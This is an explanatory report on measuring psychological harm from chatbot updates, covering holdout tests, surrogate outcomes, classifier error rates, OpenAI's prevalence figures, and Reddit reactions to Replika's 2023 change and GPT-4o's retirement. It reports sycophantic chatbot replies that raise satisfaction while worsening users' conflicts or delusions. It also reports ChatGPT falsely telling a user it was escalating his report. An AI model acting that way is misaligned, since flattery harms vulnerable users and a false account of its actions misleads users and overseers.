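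These figures assume that the company learns of every case and that the groups stay comparable. The company would have to keep counting people who had quit ChatGPT, and to send urgent safety fixes to the holdout group too.

Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. Comparing users with a holdout group that missed ten updates in a row would measure the updates' combined effect, which is worth knowing, but it wouldn't identify which update caused harm. If nine of the updates helped users, their benefits could also hide the harm from the tenth.

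The company could instead give the holdout group every update except the one it wanted to study. It would then have to keep an old component working alongside new ones for months, and the update's effect might depend on the other updates. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving tests among the field's unsolved problems. Since no company can do this for every small change, it makes sense to reserve separate holdout groups for major changes, such as a new personality or a new kind of memory.

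People in the holdout group can also contaminate the test by using the new version elsewhere, for instance through a second account or on a partner's phone. If a fifth of the group does so, the measured difference shrinks by about a fifth, and the test needs 56% more people to detect it.

### Can an early measure stand in for a later one?

Companies that can't wait a year often rely on surrogate outcomes, which are early measures used to predict a later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several early measures into one prediction. The method uses data from an experiment that recorded the early measures but not the later outcome, along with data on people outside the experiment for whom both are known.

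The researcher uses the second set to learn how the early measures predict the later outcome. She then applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment and compares the averages:

estimated long-term effect = average predicted outcome (new version) − average predicted outcome (old version)

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They hid the later results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from Riverside's first six quarters of data and records from three other sites. The prediction came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years.

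The method assumes that the two groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures. It also assumes that the early measures predict the later outcome in the same way in both sets of data, and that the programme affects the later outcome only through the early measures. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes the last two as assuming that a relationship stays the same, either between old data and a new experiment or between people with and without the change.

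The requirement that the whole effect runs through the early measures is the weak point for chatbots. Athey and colleagues note that the two sets of data can't test it, because nobody in them has a record of both the version they received and the later outcome. If part of the effect takes another route, the prediction leaves it out:

true effect = effect predicted from the early measures + effect by other routes

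Suppose that in past data, each additional point of satisfaction with a chatbot goes with 0.10 points less loneliness a year later. An update makes the chatbot flatter people more, which raises satisfaction by half a point, so the company predicts that loneliness will fall by 0.05 points. But flattery also makes people less willing to patch up quarrels, which adds 0.12 points of loneliness over the year. Overall, loneliness rises by 0.07 points instead of falling as the company predicted.

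There is good evidence that flattery can raise satisfaction and do harm at the same time. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), researchers randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

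Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, so the study doesn't show how many friendships suffered. But a company using satisfaction as its surrogate would have preferred the version that made people less inclined to apologise. The April 2025 A/B test relied on the same kind of surrogate.

Surrogates also become less reliable when companies try to raise them directly. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that finds people active after seven days tend to stay for 60 days. If it then sends everyone a notification on day seven, more people will open the app that day, but they may be no more likely to stay.

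A chatbot company could improve its predictions by adding measures closer to the feared harm, such as sleep, contact with friends or willingness to apologise. It would still need some long trials to check that these measures predict what happens later. The workshop participants concluded that nobody can validate a surrogate without some long experiments. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have passed such checks across several studies.

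### Many outcomes and early stopping

Measuring more outcomes creates a different problem, because each one is another chance of a false alarm. If an update has no effect at all and the company tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Sadeghi and colleagues report that Microsoft typically ran more than 1,000 tests a month, each with tens and sometimes hundreds of measures. At that scale, staff inevitably see many false alarms and may learn to dismiss the real ones too.

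The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of outcomes. With 20 outcomes, each would be tested at 0.25% instead of 5%. Detecting the 10% rise in signs of distress would then take about 2.1 million people in each group instead of 1.1 million. This correction can be too strict for a safety check, since it makes real harm easier to miss. A company could instead name one or two main harms before the test and judge them at the usual level. If any other measure looked worrying, the company could repeat the test with new users, since a false alarm would be unlikely to recur.

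Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a company looks at a test five times at even intervals and stops as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. A stopping rule prevents this by fixing in advance when the company may look and how strong the evidence must be each time.

Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) developed such a rule at Meta, described in *Let Them Peek*. Each day from the fifth, it estimates the chance that the update will pass when the test ends. The company launches the update if that chance is high enough, abandons it if the chance is low enough, and otherwise continues the test. Applied to about 2,000 of Meta's tests, the rule cut the average length from 14 days to about eight while keeping false positives near the 10% the researchers had allowed.

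The stopping rule works well, but it makes slow harm harder to detect. If a harm takes a month to reach half its final size, ending a test on day eight instead of day 14 reduces the share of the harm that appears during the test from 28% to 17%. Tests that stop early for a good result also tend to exaggerate the benefit, because results inflated by chance are more likely to reach the stopping threshold.

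Perini and colleagues observe that staff often delay acting on an early result while they wait for guardrail metrics (measures that an update must not make worse) to settle. If the update has already failed, waiting gives it more chances to pass by luck, so they want software to enforce the rule. For a chatbot, the company should write the harm measures into the rule from the start, so that nobody has to choose between following it and checking for harm.

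The rule can also differ for good and bad results. A company could withdraw an update as soon as signs of harm crossed a limit it had set in advance. If early ratings were good, it could launch the update to most users but keep a holdout group and continue measuring the slower outcomes.

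## How can harm in private conversations be counted?

A company can detect only the harms it has a way to count, whether it runs a trial or monitors a product in use. Many signs of harm appear in private conversations, and no team could read those of a billion people. OpenAI uses software to flag worrying conversations, then estimates prevalence, the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period. Its fullest account of this is *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers three kinds of distress.

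### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI first wrote taxonomies, which are detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should and should not respond. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's responses or giving advice.

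OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms. The second category was suicide and self-harm, which the company expected to cover the most acute cases of depression. The third was emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Three former US consumer protection officials object in a brief from Georgetown Law (2025) that OpenAI did not explain why it left out other problems, such as substance abuse.

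| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The percentages therefore correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of emotional reliance. Adding these numbers would count some people twice, because some users showed more than one sign.

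The software looks for signs in text but can't diagnose anyone. It might flag a nurse who describes a patient's mania in the first person, and it will miss someone who never mentions his plans.

A weekly figure is also not enough to tell how many people are affected over a year. If the same people show signs of psychosis every week, the yearly share is 0.07%, which would suggest a small group with lasting illness. If different people do so each week, it is 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%, which would suggest a much larger group with brief crises. OpenAI has not said which is closer to the truth.

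### How much did ChatGPT's answers improve?

OpenAI published these figures to show the effect of its update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. It estimated that responses falling short of its taxonomies had become 65–80% less common in live conversations. It also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, and had clinicians rate more than 1,800 responses. The three methods gave quite different results:

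| Fall in undesired responses | Live conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 89% (from 73% of responses to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

Part of the gap may come from different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two methods used the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline.

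The automated test probably exaggerates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model graded the answers, and OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions badly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores about 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test do not represent ordinary use.

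The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. If each had rejected half the responses at random, two of them would have agreed 50% of the time, so the actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. No automated score can be much more reliable than the judgements used to check it. OpenAI reported no agreement figure for whether a given user showed signs of psychosis, which is the judgement that matters most for estimating prevalence.

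All three methods measure what the model writes. OpenAI reported no results for users, such as whether more sought help or fewer went to hospital. It also gave only one prevalence estimate for each sign, so readers can't tell from the figures whether fewer people were in distress after the update. Better answers to someone in a delusional state are still worth having and may well have prevented some crises, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many.

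The next major safety update has the same limitation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short notes on worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. A request that looks harmless on its own may look different if the same person talked about suicide last week. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses in tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, they improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

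OpenAI did not give the starting levels. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. In the second case, most responses would still be unsafe. The tests imitated high-risk conversations, and the company again published no results from real users.

### Why rare signs are hard to count

A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can make few mistakes and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. An invented classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

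| | If 700 people show signs | If 1,400 people show signs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 630 | 1,260 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,997 | 4,993 |
| Total flagged | 5,627 | 6,253 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 11% | 20% |

With 700 true cases of psychosis, only about one flag in nine is correct. If the number of cases doubles, the total number of flags rises by only 11%, which someone watching that total could easily mistake for a minor fluctuation.

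An analyst who knows how often the classifier errs can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, (0.563% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) gives the right answer, 0.07%. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false-flag rate. From the same flags, an analyst who believes this rate is 0.45% would estimate a true share of 0.13%, while one who believes it is 0.55% would estimate 0.01%.

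OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote. It compares its task to testing for a rare disease and says that it must tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. It has not published its error rates. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users that its software flagged, the false-flag rate must be below 0.07%, far lower than in the example. OpenAI may instead have corrected a larger number to get 0.07%, in which case readers would need to know how it made the correction.

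People have to read conversations to measure the classifier's errors. Reading a few hundred flagged conversations would show roughly what share of flags are correct. Finding the missed cases is much harder. In the example, the classifier misses 70 of the 994,373 people it does not flag, so a reviewer would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 unflagged people, on average, to find one missed case.

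The classifier's error rates can also change when the product changes. If a new version of a chatbot asks users more often how they are feeling, more of them will write about their feelings, and the classifier may flag more of them by mistake. In the example, a rise in the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.563% would look the same as a doubling of true cases. Reviewers therefore need to recheck the classifier on conversations with each major version.

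More use can inflate the count as well. Suppose a classifier checks messages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.05% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 100 has a 0.1% chance. These chances are about as large as the prevalence figures OpenAI reported. An update that made people chat more would raise the share of flagged users even if nobody felt worse.

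### What happens when the definition changes?

OpenAI warned that its future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones" because it keeps refining its taxonomies and tools. These changes are reasonable, but they can make it impossible to identify a trend. Suppose a company reports that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania one October and 0.10% the next, after adding isolated delusions to the definition. The true rate might have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

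The company could solve this by applying both definitions to the second October's conversations. If the old definition gave 0.05%, readers would know that the signs it covers had become less common and that the wider definition explained the higher total. The company could also apply the new definition to the old conversations, if it had kept them.

OpenAI's February 2026 report on mental health and its May 2026 update gave no new prevalence figures. In October 2026 it released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The main figures in that report are about time spent, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a pause.

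The report also said that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many chats would have ended that soon anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the reminders worked.

Other companies' figures would show whether OpenAI's are unusual, but Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

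The former officials writing for Georgetown Law want companies to disclose safety data in real time, use consistent criteria and follow the same measures over the years. They argue that occasional blog posts with metrics that companies choose themselves are not enough. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, has also called for more disclosure. Santa Clara University reports his warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. A fixed schedule would help, because people would notice if a company that had promised quarterly figures left out a bad quarter.

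Outside researchers can already produce comparable figures for what models write. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on the same 969 opening messages, selected or adapted from WildChat, a public collection of anonymised ChatGPT conversations. It checked the replies for behaviour such as flattery, claims to have emotions and offers to replace human relationships. xAI's Grok-3 failed 67% of the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 14%. The failure rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell only from 31% to 29% between February and September 2026.

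These messages had been public since May 2026, so a company could have trained its models to do well on them. But Grok-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the lowest failure rates, also did best on a set of longer conversations that Huang and colleagues had kept private, so the comparison seems trustworthy. It can't be used to estimate how often such replies occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that were likely to provoke them.

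### Reading conversations without exposing users

Privacy-preserving analysis is meant to let staff learn from conversations without reading them. Typically, a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and staff see only descriptions of groups large enough to hide any individual. Unlike a classifier with fixed categories, this method can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

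The minimum group size protects users but hides rare harm. If staff see only groups of at least 1,000 people, they won't notice 300 users who have come to believe the chatbot is sending them secret instructions. Lowering the limit to 100 would reveal this group but would make it easier to identify someone in it.

Another approach is to analyse only the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that a company can't observe psychological harm directly in its usage data. They instead look for eight kinds of risky reply, such as claiming to be conscious or promising always to agree with the user.

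A classifier that needs little compute screens every reply, and a language model then examines only the suspicious ones. On WildChat, this screening reduced the language model's work by 97%. On examples that a person had labelled, 86% of the whole system's flags were correct and it caught 76% of the risky replies, averaged over the eight kinds. But risky replies were far more common in these examples than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of flags will be wrong there.

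Counting a chatbot's risky replies suits comparisons between versions of a product, since a company can do it before and after an update. It protects privacy better than analysing users' messages, though the replies often repeat what the user said. A risky reply also counts the same whether the person reading it is amused or delusional.

### Human reviewers and test accounts

People can understand context that a classifier misses, such as irony or a quotation from a novel, but they can read only a tiny fraction of conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group cannot keep up with millions of messages.

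The hypothetical classifier would flag about five million of 900 million weekly users each week. OpenAI would need about 10,000 reviewers to assess them all, if each reviewer could assess 100 people a day. A small team can do more good by reading a random sample to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

Outsiders can look for missed cases by posing as users in distress, since they know in advance which conversations should trigger an alert. The charity Common Sense Media did this with the parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. If the system had an independent 50% chance of catching each case, the chance of it missing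 12 out of 12 would be about 1 in 4,000.

OpenAI disputes the result. According to Geo News, the company said alerts may take hours to become active after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, so most of the testing may have finished too early. Common Sense replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts.

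Test accounts can show that a system misses obvious cases, but real teenagers may hint at their distress in ways that testers don't think of. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the alerts' failure rate and usual delay among the remaining unknowns. OpenAI could estimate both with its own scripted accounts and publish the results.

### Asking users

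A survey inside the product can cover things that users may never mention in a conversation, such as sleep, work and friendships. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and MIT used this approach in autumn 2024, analysing survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. A company could show a few questions to a random sample of users each month and track the averages.

The people in most trouble may be the least likely to answer the survey. If 2% of users were in serious distress and responded half as often as everyone else, only about 1% of respondents would be in serious distress. The trend would still be useful if this gap in response rates stayed the same, but an update that upset people could also make them less willing to fill in the company's questionnaire.

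A user survey can miss people with delusions, who may not recognise them and may report that life has never been better. It also misses anyone who has stopped using the product. To find such people, a company would have to contact former users or, with permission, ask their relatives.

### Studying donated conversations

Users can also give researchers their complete chat histories, which show how a problem develops over months. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes how a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. The team classified the messages using 28 codes for behaviour such as telling the user that an idea is worth a million dollars. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

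These 19 cases can't show how common such harm is, and without a comparison group they can't show whether flattery caused it. But such logs can suggest which patterns a company should look for among its other users.

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, studied a single case in more depth. Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in 2025 believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed more than a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This suggests that software could have detected the problem, but it doesn't prove OpenAI was running those tools on live conversations at the time.

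When Brooks recovered, he tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review at OpenAI. A company that relies on complaints to count harm would have missed this case.

### Why incident databases can't supply the total

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. They are public, cover many companies and can alert people to a new kind of harm. But they are biased towards reports in English, and because journalists tend to report sudden, dramatic events, a slow loss of confidence or friendship is unlikely to appear in them.

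Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

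A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) contained eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general reports, the researchers counted one individual harm in 2024 and four in 2025. Counting entries can therefore give a very different impression from counting victims.

Even an accurate count reflects three things at once: how willing people are to report harm, how many people use chatbots, and how often use leads to harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the last two for the United States. They estimated that conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number of these conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%.

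These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the 0.15% estimate from October 2025 applied to all the main chatbots throughout both years. They also based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult conversations. Ordinary conversations probably produce fewer bad responses, so the figure of 4 million is probably too high. The fall in the share of bad responses is more plausible, since OpenAI's later models did better on those tests. Both figures cover only the chatbots' responses and don't measure what happened to the people who received them.

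### The conflict with privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor or a friend, often because they believe nobody else will find out. How far a company may intrude on that privacy depends partly on whether it wants to count cases or intervene in them.

A company can estimate how common a harm is from a sample of its users. If OpenAI analysed the conversations of one user in 1,000, it would cover 900,000 of the 900 million weekly users it had in early 2026. If 0.07% of them were affected, it could expect to find about 630 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 8% of its true value if the classifier made no mistakes. The company could delete names before the analysis, and it would not have to analyse the conversations of the other 99.9% of users. Wrongly flagging someone would slightly distort the estimate but have no consequences for that person.

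Intervening requires software to check everyone's conversations and identify the users, so a mistake can have serious consequences. With the invented classifier, eight out of nine alerts to a parent or the police would be about someone who showed no signs of psychosis or mania. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police at the time. Human therapists in the United States have a duty to report some of these dangers.

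Consent can ease the conflict. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact who would be notified if the user seemed to need support. But people who believe they are on a secret mission may not sign up, and someone who chose a contact while well may later resent the alert.

The safety summaries of May 2026 involve a similar trade-off. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluation, so some probably contain mistakes about very sensitive matters. Deleting them quickly limits the damage from such mistakes but also removes information researchers would need to follow a person's state of mind over a year.

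Intervening can also make the count unreliable. If teenagers learn that the company may alert their parents when they mention self-harm, some will get help sooner and others will stop mentioning it. Either change would lower the share of flagged users, and the company could not tell from the conversations alone which had happened.

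## How can harm caused by a change be told apart from harm that would have happened anyway?

Even a perfect count of users in distress would include people who would have been in distress anyway. To find out how many cases a model update caused, researchers have to estimate how many would have occurred without it, and a controlled trial does this best. But no published trial covers Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 or OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in 2025, two changes that users loudly protested, so researchers have had to rely mainly on what people wrote online before and after the changes.

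### How many suicides would happen anyway?

The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If it applied to the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2026, the expected number of suicides among them would be:

900 million × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000 a year

That is about 1,560 a week. The true number could be much higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age and country. But many thousands of regular users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Because they used it every week, many would have used it in their last days, and some would have told it how they felt.

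A news report of a user's death therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported three deaths, which is tiny next to 81,000, but they could only report the cases they found. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, 810 more people would die each year. Nobody would notice this in the total, because suicide rates often change by more than 1% from year to year. A 1% fall, which would save 810 lives a year, would be just as hard to see.

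A transcript can still be strong evidence about a single case. If a chatbot encouraged someone to die, the company should fix the fault without waiting for statistics. But the transcript can't show how many other users died for the same reason, or how many found help because of a better conversation.

The same calculation works for an update used only briefly. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so about 620 suicides would be expected among them during the five days that HH, the sycophantic version OpenAI withdrew, was in use. If HH had raised the rate by 10%, there would have been about 62 more suicides. A complete list of deaths might well have revealed a rise that large, but a company seldom learns that a user has died.

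### Do companion chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people seek them out?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who used Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who used it mainly for entertainment, work or curiosity. Using the app for companionship may have made them unhappy. Unhappiness may instead have led them to use it that way, since people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to do so. This second possibility is called reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause.

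The researchers discuss both possibilities and say that their survey can't establish causation. The headline of the university's summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is worded less carefully. The same survey found that people who used the app more intensively overall reported higher well-being, which would count as proof of benefit if the first result counted as proof of harm.

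Self-selection adds to the difficulty. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked with at least three characters, which excluded anyone who quit sooner because they felt worse, or because they felt better and no longer needed the app. Only 237 participants shared their chat histories, and they chose which conversations to include.

Following the same people over time should help to establish what came first. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed the same people twice, an average of a year apart. After adjusting for initial well-being and later use, the Stanford team found no direct link between how people first used the app and how they felt a year later. The link was indirect, through use at the time of the second survey, when people who were using the app more also felt worse. Since the researchers measured that use and well-being at the same time, this step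 has the same problem as the original survey. The estimated indirect effect was also very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned, and they had been less happy at the start than those who didn't. Simply comparing the two surveys' averages could therefore have shown a decline even if nobody's well-being had changed. The researchers adjusted for this but acknowledge that they could not correct for differences they hadn't measured.

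Other events during a study can also distort its results. The surveys ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and the researchers had no access to Character.AI's records of changes to its models, moderation or design. If an update made the characters colder halfway through, the results would mix its effects with those of companionship in general.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes a product for some people or at a known time, so researchers can make a comparison. It can avoid reverse causation if users' moods did not affect when the change happened. The change to Replika in February 2023 is an example.

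*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal of erotic role-play from Replika, an app where roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their AI companion. On 3 February Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, including for paying adults. Companions that had always flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". Luka had given no warning, and users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version.

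The researchers analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. Daily posts rose from 93 before the update to 374 after it, and daily negative posts rose from 23 to 141. The total number of posts with terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

Software had classified the posts, so two of the researchers checked the labels by reading 100 posts marked as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65. In 60, the writer linked the sadness to changes in Replika, and in 40 to losing the companion altogether.

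The researchers tested whether forums turn negative every February and whether users complain about every update. In 2023 the average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February, but in 2022 it fell by one point after the same date. The share fell by four points after Luka added a feature called Ask Replika in June 2023. Together with the sudden timing and users' own explanations, these comparisons leave little doubt that the removal caused the rise in negative posts.

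The harm would have been easier to measure if Luka had removed the feature only in Italy, because users elsewhere could have served as a comparison group. The restoration may still allow a comparison, since someone who joined on 31 January could go back to the old version but someone who joined on 2 February could not. People who joined a few days apart are probably much alike, so a lasting difference in their well-being would be hard to explain except by their access to the old version. A researcher would need Luka's records to find these users, and there may be too few of them to detect anything but a large effect.

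### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

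Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A business owner said losing the model without notice was a huge blow.

Many users were also angry that they had no say. Of the 31 posts that used coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai calls this pattern only suggestive because the group of 31 is so small. Users lost an old model, received a new one and lost the ability to choose on the same day, so comparing posts from before and after that day can't show which of these upset people most.

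The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each. The people who posted could be a small share of a large number who were distressed, or most of those who felt strongly, and the posts alone don't show which.

Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users asked for access to the model, and they also objected to changes made while it was still available, such as the routing of emotional conversations to another model regardless of which model the user had picked.

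OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a second user revolt in the days before, partly over the newer model's colder personality. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but 0.1% of 900 million users is 900,000 people. The percentage also understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers.

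### How users reacted to the two changes

De Freitas and colleagues later compared the two events in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* (summarised in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
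| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both apps wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The last row covers only posts that expressed such a loss, so it doesn't mean that 20% of Replika's users had mental health problems after the update.

The reaction was stronger among Replika users. This may be because the app focuses on intimate relationships, but Replika users also had no warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o to subscribers within days, so some of the people posting could use it again for most of the 30 days after the update. Two events are too few to separate these explanations.

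The measured effect also depends on how researchers classify posts. In the 2024 analysis, about 25% of posts about Replika were negative before the update and 38% after it. That rise is about half as large as the one in the later paper, mainly because the two analyses produced different estimates of how negative the forums normally were.

### What posts on Reddit cannot show

The posts are good evidence that the updates upset people, but they don't reliably show how many people were upset, how badly or for how long. Boles notes that the researchers measured language and did not assess anyone clinically. A person who writes "depressed" may have been depressed for years. Lai adds that people write posts for an audience and may dramatise their grief.

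The share of negative posts is also a poor measure of the share of unhappy users. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day, 20 of them negative. If 40 angry users each add one post on the day after an update, the negative share rises from 20% to 43% (60 of 140), whether the product has 50,000 users or 500 million.

People whom the change helped or didn't bother had little reason to post about it. A man whose delusions faded because the new model stopped encouraging them would probably not say so on Reddit, and might not connect the two events himself. Posts therefore tend to include more about the pain a change causes than about its benefits.

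Users also influence one another. After the moderators posted hotline links, users may have felt freer to mention suicide, and reading so many grieving posts may have made some people feel worse than the update alone would have. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person. He suspects that both their personal circumstances and the apps' design contribute to their reactions.

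### Why a protective change can hurt some users

Both changes were meant to protect users. Luka was responding to concerns about minors, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. But the people most attached to a chatbot are likely to suffer most when such a change is made, though they may also benefit most from it in the long run.

That attachment can be very strong. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to a close human friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another survey, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Losing Replika scored 64, more than losing a favourite car or game character but less than losing a pet, which scored 75. Both groups came largely from online communities of enthusiasts.

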